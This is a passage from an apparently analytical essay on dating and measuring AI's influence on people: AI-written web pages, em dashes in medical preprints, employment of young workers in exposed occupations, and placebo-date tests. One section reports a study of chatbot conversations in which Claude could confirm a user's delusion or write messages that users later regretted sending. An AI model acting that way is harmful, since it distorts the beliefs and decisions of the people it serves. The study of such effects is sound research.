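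The first figure covers everything on the web at that moment, including pages that people wrote in 2009 and never updated, while the second covers only recent output. If 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones trigger the detector, a sample in which about a quarter of the pages are new would give a total of 10%. Even if AI wrote every new page from now on, the total would take years to approach 100%, because the old pages would still be there.

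The 35% figure is closer to what an analyst needs for an indicator such as the share of new text that people write, but it is less reliable. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the sites that add one may differ from the rest. The Pew researchers are somewhat reassured by a separate study in which Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive and also found that 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

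A larger study found a much higher total. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran Open Pangram on every page and a second detector on pages containing English. They corrected the results for false alarms, which they estimated partly from snapshots taken before 2022, and for missed AI text, which they estimated from collections of known origin.

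| Study | Pages counted | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | all sampled English pages | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | all languages | about 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only | 33% |

Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting its detector's raw results, which leave out the AI text that the detector missed. But missed text alone would explain the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages only if Pew's detector had missed roughly 70% of AI pages. Other differences probably matter too. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, and weighted their sample to represent the whole archive.

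Their correction isn't perfect either. Even after it, they estimate that between 0.8% and 4.9% of pages in 2019 contained AI text, depending on how well connected the site was. Hardly anyone could have been publishing with a language model that year, so most of that must be error.

The two studies agree much more closely on timing. In the corrected estimates, the AI share rose by an average of 0.2 points a year until February 2023, 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and 8.1 points a year after that. The end of 2022 is a good date for the start of the rise, but more than half of the growth since then has come after January 2025.

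AI text is most common where people are least likely to see it. Visokay and colleagues ranked and grouped sites by PageRank, Google's link-based measure. AI had written or edited 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, compared with 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and Harvard. The two least connected groups account for almost four-fifths of the total increase in AI text. Counting pages gives a dog-walking service's page as much weight as one that a million people read, so it probably overstates how much of people's reading comes from AI.

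A flagged page also doesn't show that anyone lost influence. Both studies count text that AI only edited. The owner of the dog-walking service may have decided all of the page's content and used a chatbot to write it up. A detector can give that page the same score as a site that publishes thousands of articles nobody has checked, where people have less influence over the content.

### Em dashes in medical papers

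Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, used the same day to divide medical papers. Chatbots are known for using em dashes, the long dashes that most keyboards have no key for. Czuma looked for them in 69,632 papers posted between 2020 and 2025 on medRxiv, a website for medical research that has not yet been peer reviewed. He checked only the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results and write most freely, and he registered his plan before running the main analysis.

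Files from medRxiv keep em dashes, but PubMed, the largest index of medical papers, converts most typographic punctuation to simpler characters. An analyst using PubMed's text would therefore have found almost no em dashes in any year.

The share of Discussion sections containing at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before 30 November 2022 to 11.58% from that day on. As a check, Czuma repeated the comparison using only papers from before ChatGPT, with a placebo date of 30 June 2021, and found a difference of 0.13 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. After ChatGPT's release, em dashes barely increased in acknowledgements and statements about data, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. Eight words that language models overuse, including "delve" and "underscore", became more common in the papers' abstracts over the same period.

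The yearly figures don't show a jump at the release, however.

| Year | Discussion sections with an em dash |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 4.6% |
| 2022 | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 8.0% |
| 2025 | 20.3% |

Em dash use in the papers barely changed in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Czuma suggests that doctors and medical researchers took up the new tools slowly, and that the models had to improve before authors trusted them with their own text. He cannot separate these explanations, and his study design does not prove that AI caused the later change. In 2025, em dashes were more common in papers whose authors declared that they had used AI (32% against 20%), but very few authors declared it.

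Because of this delay, the exact day matters little. Czuma's original code mistakenly placed the dividing line at the end of 2022 instead of 30 November. Correcting this and a second error, which had left out some papers from December 2025, changed the estimated rise only from 7.54 to 7.35 points. Moving the line by a year matters more. If papers from 2023 are included in the baseline, the yearly counts give a rise from 4.3% to 14.6%, or about 10.4 points. This estimate is larger because the later period no longer includes 2023, which showed no effect.

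Different signs of AI writing also appear at different times. Pew counted several of them on web pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Words typical of AI rose from about 12 to 21 per 10,000 between the first and second halves of 2023 and have increased only modestly since. Em dashes became less common over those months and did not clearly exceed their early 2023 level until the second half of 2025. The earliest figures are probably the least stable, since few pages could have been dated after ChatGPT's release by then. But an analyst who tracked only em dashes would place the change about two years later than one who tracked vocabulary.

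### Low-background steel

Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards spread radioactive particles through the atmosphere, and new steel picked up traces of them because steelmaking uses large amounts of air. Laboratories that measure very faint radiation therefore sometimes used older metal, known as low-background steel. For example, the hull of the battleship USS Indiana became part of a shielded room in Richland, Washington (Pant, 2025, *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset*).

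On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald compared data from before 2022 to low-background steel. If the comparison holds, people can still use the older data but can never add to it, because everything made later may contain traces of AI. In March 2023, the programmer John Graham-Cumming set up a website that collects sources of text from before AI writing became widespread.

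Visokay and colleagues run their detector on old web pages, which contain almost no AI-written text, to see how much it flags as AI-written. This gives a useful baseline for measuring AI authorship.

Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times*, lists several ways the comparison fails. A laboratory can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, but nobody can measure with certainty how much of a paragraph came from a machine. People still write without AI, so the supply of human text has not ended. An early date does not guarantee a human author, since the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings by 2015.

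The comparison has a more serious limit as a measure of human influence. People wrote nearly all the text on the web before 2022, but search engines and social feeds were already selecting and ranking it. Writers adapted to this. Publishers, for example, chose headlines and topics that would rank highly in search results. A page written entirely by a person in 2021 may exist only because its author expected a ranking system to promote it.

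Text from before ChatGPT is therefore a good baseline for measuring who wrote the words, but a poor one for measuring who decided what people read, because AI was already influencing those decisions by 2022.

The same is true outside culture. A measure that starts on 30 November 2022 treats all of the following as normal:

| Already in the baseline | What the measure treats as normal |
|---|---|
| Factory robots | workers with less bargaining power |
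| Credit scores | loan officers with little discretion |
| Video recommendations | viewers choosing from a list that software has made |
| Transformers in search | software that interprets what people ask |
| Early language models | readers who meet some AI text without knowing it |

The baseline also includes the pandemic and any permanent changes it caused. This has little effect on a count of AI-written pages, because neither robots nor the pandemic produced such pages. It could badly distort a measure of employment, because many things besides ChatGPT affected hiring before and after its release.

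### An indicator that begins with chatbots

Some ways of losing influence to AI have no history before ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude had the potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Because people were not having such conversations in 2021, the rate for that year is undefined rather than zero, like the share of car journeys that ended in an accident in 1750.

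The main sample covers 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a set of test conversations, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. A conversation counts as severe for beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, and as severe for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

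Anthropic reports severe potential for disempowerment in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude, then come back to say they regretted it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

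In the separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models can't fully explain the rise because it continued over several months. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the share also rose within those topics.

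Sharma and colleagues do not settle on a cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who rate conversations may have changed. Better models could also have raised the rate without any change in the troubling conversations. If users have fewer simple mistakes to complain about, they rate fewer ordinary conversations, and the troubling ones make up a larger share of those rated.

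None of the usual checks on a start date work here, because there is no pre-trend to subtract and a placebo date in 2021 would have no data on either side. Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023, so even a complete record of its conversations would begin after ChatGPT's launch.

One solution is to divide by the number of people instead of the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, at the rate they found. That is about nine a day for every million people in the world. The figure was practically zero in early November 2022, which gives the measure a baseline. But it would also rise whenever more people used chatbots, even if the conversations stayed the same.

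A baseline of zero also ignores the advice people got before ChatGPT. They asked friends, priests, fortune tellers and advice columnists whether to leave a partner, and some of the answers were bad. Nobody recorded how often those conversations left someone with a false belief or a decision that was not their own. Without that record, an analyst can count how many people now take such questions to a chatbot, but can't tell whether they are more easily influenced than they were in 2021.

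## The ChatGPT date tested on employment records

If Duvenaud is right that people's bargaining power depends partly on being needed, job losses to AI should be an early sign of disempowerment. Governments and payroll companies also keep detailed records of employment, which they rarely do for more direct measures of influence.

Employment is only a proxy for human power. A clerk may keep her job after software has taken over every decision she used to make, and a man who retires early leaves the payroll without losing his vote or his savings. A headcount also doesn't measure how easily workers could find another job, which determines much of their bargaining power.

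American payroll records show young workers in exposed occupations falling behind since ChatGPT's release. Unemployment claims suggest that the trouble began months earlier.

### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. The August 2026 revision follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month.

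The economists ranked occupations using exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. They then sorted occupations into five groups by score and measured each group's employment relative to its November 2022 level, which they set to 1.

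By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, to 0.89. In the other three it had grown by about 10%, to 1.10. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 1 − 0.81 = 19%

If each set of occupations had started with 100,000 young workers, the exposed ones would now have 89,000 and the others 110,000. The exposed occupations would have 21,000 fewer young workers than the others, which is 19% of 110,000.

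Almost half of that shortfall is growth that the exposed occupations missed, and the rest is jobs they lost, so the result depends on the comparison group. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a home health aide widens the gap twice, because she is missing from one group and added to the other.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, because growth in less exposed work offset most of the decline in more exposed work.

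Firms mainly hired fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them, and base pay changed little, although pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations for workers who stayed at the same firm. The clearest loss of bargaining power so far is therefore among people trying to get their first job. Pay may take years to adjust, and ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they tend to work through tasks with it. In a calculation that included both kinds of use, a one-standard-deviation increase in handing over tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds. The figure was under 4% for workers in their late twenties and close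 to zero for those over 40.

### What the November 2022 baseline leaves out

Setting every series to 1 in November 2022 makes it easy to overlook earlier changes. To check for them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a second set of firms with records back to January 2018. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed fifth in the first months of the pandemic, probably because of remote work. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and had been falling for more than two years when ChatGPT came out.

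| Anchor date | Relative change by mid-2026, most exposed against least exposed |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 average | about −17 points |
| Mid-2020 peak | about −30 points |
| November 2022 | about −18 points |

For this indicator, starting from GPT-2 in 2019 gives nearly the same result as starting from ChatGPT in November 2022, because by then the exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position. This holds as long as the 2019 baseline ends before the pandemic. An analyst who started in mid-2020 would find a decline almost twice as large, but 13 points of it would only reverse the pandemic boom. The records don't go back far enough to test the transformer (2017) or AlexNet (2012) as start dates.

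The true start of the decline could also be later than November 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 when they compared workers within the same firm in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. They concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline, which would put 2023 in the baseline. But in their August revision, the within-firm estimates had become sensitive to how they cleaned the data, so the 2024 date is also uncertain.

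Controlling for education makes a larger difference. Occupations that language models can help with tend to employ graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18% decline for the most exposed fifth shrank to 9%. With the firms they could follow only from 2021, the decline shrank from 19% to 6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This control might also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the written, formally taught knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without it as a range.

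ADP's clients are not a cross-section of the economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the 2.2-point estimate includes zero. Results from the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, and part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

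### Unemployment claims rose from early 2022

In a paper revised in October 2026, Frank and colleagues combined monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate unemployment risk. This is roughly the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. The claims identify only 22 broad groups of occupations, whose exposure scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

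Unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to AI rose from a low point in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release, and levelled off after it. If ChatGPT had caused the change, the steepest rise should have come after November 2022. Exposed workers normally claim benefits much less often than others, but this gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

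The researchers also looked for structural breaks without specifying any date in advance. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and ran the same procedure on each group's monthly series. The procedure splits a series into stretches of at least 12 months and measures how far each month lies from the average of its stretch. For each number of breaks from zero to ten, it finds the dates that minimize the sum of the squared distances. More breaks always improve the fit, so a penalty for each extra one determines how many to keep.

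All five groups had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. Only the three most exposed groups had another, between April and June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Their risk flattened or fell at that break, whereas one would expect it to rise if AI were displacing these workers.

The 12-month rule makes these dates less exact than they look. The breaks from April 2020 to April 2023 in the two most exposed groups are 12 months apart, the closest spacing the rule allows. Once the procedure had placed a break in April 2022, it could not place another at ChatGPT's release seven months later. It could have placed the break in November instead of April, so the April date is some evidence for a change in the spring. However, the April break also appears in the least exposed groups, so it dates a change in the whole labour market. The evidence that exposed workers in particular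 were losing ground is that their usual advantage shrank.

### Interest rates and other rival causes

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, in its steepest series of increases for four decades. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and firms that borrow to grow may then hire less. To see how much of the change in unemployment risk could reflect interest rates, Frank and colleagues compared several models. In simplified form, the main comparison uses

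log(risk) = a + b × exposure + c × after + d × (exposure × after) + r × rate + s × (exposure × rate)

The variable "after" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before. The number d measures how much more exposed occupations worsened than unexposed ones after ChatGPT's release, and s measures any difference in how the two groups respond to interest rates.

Without the s term, d is highly significant and implies that risk in a fully exposed occupation rose by about 82% relative to an unexposed one. With the s term and further combinations of the same variables included, d becomes slightly negative and is no longer significant. In a version with interest rates but no ChatGPT date, a fully exposed occupation has 66% less risk than an unexposed one when the rate is zero, but only 19% less when it is 5%. This change in the gap is most of the narrowing seen in the claims data.

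This shows that interest rates could account for the whole post-launch effect, but not that they did. Before ChatGPT's release, the rate was above 3% only in October and November 2022, and it never fell below that level during the rest of the study, so the data can barely separate the effect of high rates from the effect of ChatGPT. The researchers describe the models as an accounting of variance and do not claim to have identified a cause.

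This overlap is their main reason for calling the launch "a faulty natural experiment". In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control separates two otherwise similar periods or groups, but the periods before and after November 2022 differ in several ways besides ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. From the 2022 tax year, American firms also had to spread deductions for research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years. Remote work had changed how firms recruit and train beginners.

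An older AI tool could explain a rise that began before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues reject GitHub Copilot as the cause, because risk also rose early in exposed occupations outside programming. This argument is convincing for exposed occupations as a whole, but Copilot could still have had a smaller effect on programmers. In a few states, including California and Washington, the risk for computing workers did rise after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers accept that AI may have contributed there.

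They are less thorough about AI that came before language models. They know of no other early AI technology that could have affected so many of the same occupations. Acemoglu and colleagues' study of job advertisements did find less hiring at workplaces suited to the AI of 2010 to 2018, but it found no detectable effect across whole occupations. It would be odd for software that firms had been adopting for a decade to cause a sudden rise in early 2022.

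### Graduates who started work before ChatGPT

New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of newly started jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all newly started jobs:

gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

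If the class of 2022 took 5% of all jobs started in a given month but only 4% of the exposed ones, its gap would be −20%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost identical paths in their first two years after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took significantly fewer jobs exposed to AI than those earlier classes had at the same stage. This shortfall existed both before and after ChatGPT's release and changed little at the release. The least exposed occupations had no such shortfall. But the recent classes also took fewer well-paid jobs, so the problem went beyond exposure to AI. These students had spent part of their degrees under pandemic restrictions, which could have affected their prospects before ChatGPT was released.

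The same profiles also show that a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who took exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, while earlier graduates who took such jobs had searched for less time. But the data on job starts ended in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the newest graduates for a shorter period. When they followed every class for 12 months, the reversal disappeared.

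The pay data fit the AI explanation better. The salary premium for first jobs exposed to AI was about 70% smaller after ChatGPT's release than before, although the salaries are estimates from a data company's model. But after the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that language models can help with found work slightly sooner, which would be surprising if AI had made their skills worthless.

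*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports larger losses. For new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. ADP's data on base pay within occupations would miss much of this, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop does not lower the recorded pay of programmers. A weaker job market for young people can therefore affect which jobs they accept before it affects the pay of those already in the occupation. Unemployment among new graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

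### Why the two studies disagree

The payroll and unemployment studies use the same exposure scores but count different people.

| | Payroll study | Unemployment study |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | people in work, by age | people claiming benefits, all ages |
| Period | January 2018 to June 2026 | January 2015 to October 2025 |
| Before ChatGPT | exposed young workers lose their pandemic gains | exposed workers' risk rises from early 2022 |
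| After ChatGPT | young workers fall further behind | risk levels off |
| With interest rates taken into account | decline almost unchanged | no significant post-launch effect |

If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, benefit claims will barely show it, because people who have never had a job can't lose one. Claims could therefore have levelled off even while first jobs were becoming scarcer. The LinkedIn data cover some of these beginners, but only until the end of 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since then.

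The studies also handle interest rates differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. Exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates on average, since the most sensitive jobs include construction. Adjusting for rate sensitivity changed the decline for young workers only from 17.9% to 17.8%. But those estimates come from before 2020 and mostly capture industries that make goods, so they may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. Frank and colleagues instead estimated from their data how exposed occupations moved with the rate, which captures office work but can hardly separate the effect of the rate from that of ChatGPT.

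The period after rates peaked is a better test. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, note that the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after the peak. They also argue that if exposed occupations were only losing the gains of a pandemic boom, their relative decline should have stopped in late 2022, when they had returned to near their pre-pandemic position, but it continued for more than three years. Both points count strongly against a purely temporary cause.

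The payroll data do not establish that AI is the cause. Frank and colleagues reply that the data show a steadily widening gap with no sudden drop in November 2022, and that the gap shrinks once education is taken into account. They see this as a sign of a weak market for graduates in general. The absence of a sudden drop is only weak evidence against AI, because firms adopted chatbots gradually and the models kept improving. The education result is harder to dismiss, as is Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler's finding, from job advertisements and online profiles, that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to ADP's records and found that AI exposure still mattered.

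Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates and that other critics pointed to overhiring or the pandemic. "Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told the magazine, "it's not going away." That persistence matters for measuring young people's bargaining power even if the cause turns out not to be AI, but measuring AI's effect on that power requires knowing the cause.

The unemployment study shows that any measure of AI's effect on jobs needs data from well before 2022 and a way to account for interest rates and the pandemic. It does not support using an earlier AI milestone as the start date. Exposed workers' unemployment risk was at its low point in early 2022, so it appears to rise steeply when measured from then. Measured from November 2022, it looks roughly flat. Measured from before the pandemic, overall risk has also changed little, but exposed workers have lost much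 of their usual advantage over other workers.

Using the date each firm adopted AI would avoid the need for a single national start date. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises two studies that compared firms in this way. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI sharply reduced junior employment relative to firms that did not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether their employer encouraged the use of AI. Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect employment, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. Still, the Danish result is evidence against attributing the whole decline to AI.

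### ChatGPT compared with computers and the internet

Young workers make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, studies the total. It compares how quickly the mix of occupations changed after computers, the internet and ChatGPT each arrived. A standard measure of such change is the dissimilarity index:

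D = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|

If 2% of all workers moved from office jobs to care work and nothing else changed, D would be 2%.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the researchers who wrote the Budget Lab's October 2025 report, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did over the same length of time after computers or the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady.

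The Budget Lab's 2026 update again found little relationship between exposure and changes in total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A follow-up study by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn found the same after adjusting for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. A 2026 Brookings review likewise found that change over the previous three years was about as fast as in the earlier periods and had not accelerated since ChatGPT's release.

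This comparison depends on three start dates. The review uses 1984 for commercial computing and 1996 for the commercial internet. Both dates mark a technology's spread rather than its invention, since IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 and the first website dates from 1991. ChatGPT's release is the natural counterpart for AI. Dating AI from AlexNet in 2012 would instead mean comparing 2026 with 1998, fourteen years into the computer era, when office work had already changed a great deal. Slow change in the first few years is also weak evidence about later change, since computers took decades to transform workplaces.

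The faster change began before ChatGPT, so a 2022 baseline already includes some of it. Starting in 2019 captures more of the change. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades. It changed more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when many people left farming for factories and offices. But the years from 2019 to 2024 also include the pandemic, and an index of the occupational mix counts a waiter who became a warehouse worker in 2020 the same way as a translator who lost her job to a chatbot.

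The division of income between workers and owners is a broader proxy for how much the economy depends on people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks capital's share of income, which rises as labour's share falls, as one of twelve signs of a transformation by AI. It rates this evidence as strong because the share has kept rising. But the share began rising long before ChatGPT, so the increase is no reason to prefer November 2022 as the start date.

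## Rival and false dates tried on the same data

Unemployment risk among exposed workers began rising months before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the rise to ChatGPT. Researchers can catch this mistake by measuring the same series from several dates, including some when AI could hardly have had an effect. Brogly and McElroy (2025) did this on a large scale in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*

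### Headlines before and after six AI models

Brogly and McElroy collected about 451 million headlines and link captions from 26,212 news websites, covering September 2016 to June 2023. A language-processing program measured 175 features of each text, such as its use of pronouns, numbers and people's names. The researchers averaged each feature by day, for 708 days, and fitted a regression of the form

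feature = a + b × T + c × D + d × P

T counts the days since the data began. D is 0 before a model's release and 1 after it, and P counts the days since the release. b is the trend before the release, c is any sudden jump, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. The researchers counted a sustained change if d was statistically significant.

They were mainly interested in ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot separate from GitHub's coding assistant. But they also tried the dates of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in December 2021 without opening it to the public. They expected to find little at these earlier dates, but many features changed significantly after them, even after Gopher, which no news website could have used.

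They therefore treated the earlier dates as controls. They report that 44 features had no sustained change after ChatGPT or Copilot, 13 changed after one or both but not after the control dates, and 91 changed after one or both but also after at least one earlier model. Without the controls, 104 features would have seemed to respond to chatbots.

### Why so many dates show a break

A series that bends gradually will appear to break at almost any date an analyst tests. Suppose the frequency of some feature is t², where t is the number of years since 2017, and the data run to 2023. This curve has no real break. If an analyst splits the series at 2019 and fits a straight line to each part, the slope is 2 before the split and 8 after it. With a split at 2021, the slopes are 4 and 10. The trend appears to steepen by 6 wherever the series is split. The pandemic or a gradual change in which websites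 the archive collected could have bent the headline series in this way.

Autocorrelation makes these false breaks look more certain than they are. Each day's average resembles the previous day's, so 708 days contain much less information than 708 independent measurements. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) notes that series of this kind are usually autocorrelated and that the analysis must account for it. If the correlation between one measurement and the next were 0.8, 708 days would contain about as much information as 79 independent measurements, and the margins of error would need to be about three times as wide. Brogly and McElroy did not correct for autocorrelation because doing so in hundreds of regressions would have taken too much time and memory.

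The number of tests is another problem. Testing 175 features against two release dates takes 350 regressions, and about 17 of them would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if nothing had changed. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00014.

The 13 remaining features also look weaker on inspection. The paper's table marks seven of them "Yes" for either GPT-3 or Gopher, which seems to mean that they also changed after a control date. Five of the other six miss the corrected threshold. The reported totals don't add up either, because 44, 13 and 91 make 148, which leaves 27 features unaccounted for. Three features appear in the tables of both changed and unchanged features.

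The data also end only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so about 60 of the 708 days fall after it. An earlier study from Brogly's group, *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023* (2024), found no significant change in clickbait after ChatGPT and listed the same short period as a limitation. Headlines could have changed substantially in the following three years, but headline style would still be only a distant proxy for human influence.

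### Comparing the size of breaks

A false date can easily produce a significant result, so a more useful test is whether the real date produces an unusually large one. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, fitted a similar regression to the abstracts of 638,937 scientific preprints, with corrections for autocorrelation and multiple tests. They often found changes already under way at earlier placebo dates, but November 2022 gave the largest change in trend in 19 of the 20 comparisons they checked. A smooth curve like t² would not produce that result, because every date would give the same change in trend.

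The regression can still miss temporary effects. Use of "delve" in these abstracts rose sharply and then fell back, so its estimated change in trend was slightly negative and not significant. So Hubarava and Ineichen also projected each old trend forward and measured how far the actual figures differed from it in 2023 and 2024.

In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), a comparison with placebo dates weakened a seemingly strong result. The paper tested whether adapting web pages for AI search tools brought them more visitors from ChatGPT. The regression found an 82% jump with a p-value of 0.001. However, placebo dates in the 26 weeks before the change produced jumps of similar size, including one that was larger. Judged against those, the p-value was 0.16, and the paper calls its result only suggestive.

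### Words from ChatGPT in unscripted speech

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate comparison for every word. The current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, which a trained classifier selected as unscripted. Unscripted speech is useful here because speakers have to produce the words themselves, whereas writers can paste a chatbot's words into an essay.

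The researchers first asked GPT models to edit texts that people wrote before ChatGPT, and scored each word by how much more often it appeared in the edited versions. "Delve" scored highest. They then estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words whose use had followed a similar path over the previous six years. They excluded words with similar meanings and words that ChatGPT particularly favours or avoids, since ChatGPT might have affected those too.

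The gap between a word and its synthetic control should stay flat until the release and change afterwards. Across 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, the typical slope of the gap was 0.001 before the release, or about 0.2% a year in either direction. The typical change in slope afterwards was 0.015, or about 3.5% a year. However, the flat start is partly a result of the method, which picks the weights that keep the gap small before the release. A gap that stays small for six years can't have a steep slope.

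Yakura and colleagues also moved the break month by month through the data. For the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, the average change in slope was close to zero at all 28 placebo dates and 0.033 at the real release. It was larger, at 0.042, with the break in September 2023, so the method dates the change only roughly. The paper describes repeating the regression at each placebo date, but not rebuilding the synthetic controls. If the controls stayed the same, near-zero results were easier to get at the placebo dates, because the researchers had already fitted the controls to those months.

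The comparison between words doesn't have this weakness, because it covers the same months for every word. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words at random, the average change for the top 36 rarely exceeded 0.013, compared with a real average of 0.030. Of those 36 words, 28 became more common. This is much better evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the timing alone. If the researchers had looked only for the clearest changes after November 2022, they would have found steep falls in the use of "pandemic" and "vaccine", and rises in technical words such as "python".

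The end date also matters. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control. In the last six months of data it was about 15% less common than the control, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. An analyst who measured only the net change since 2022 would miss the earlier rise and conclude that people had moved away from the word.

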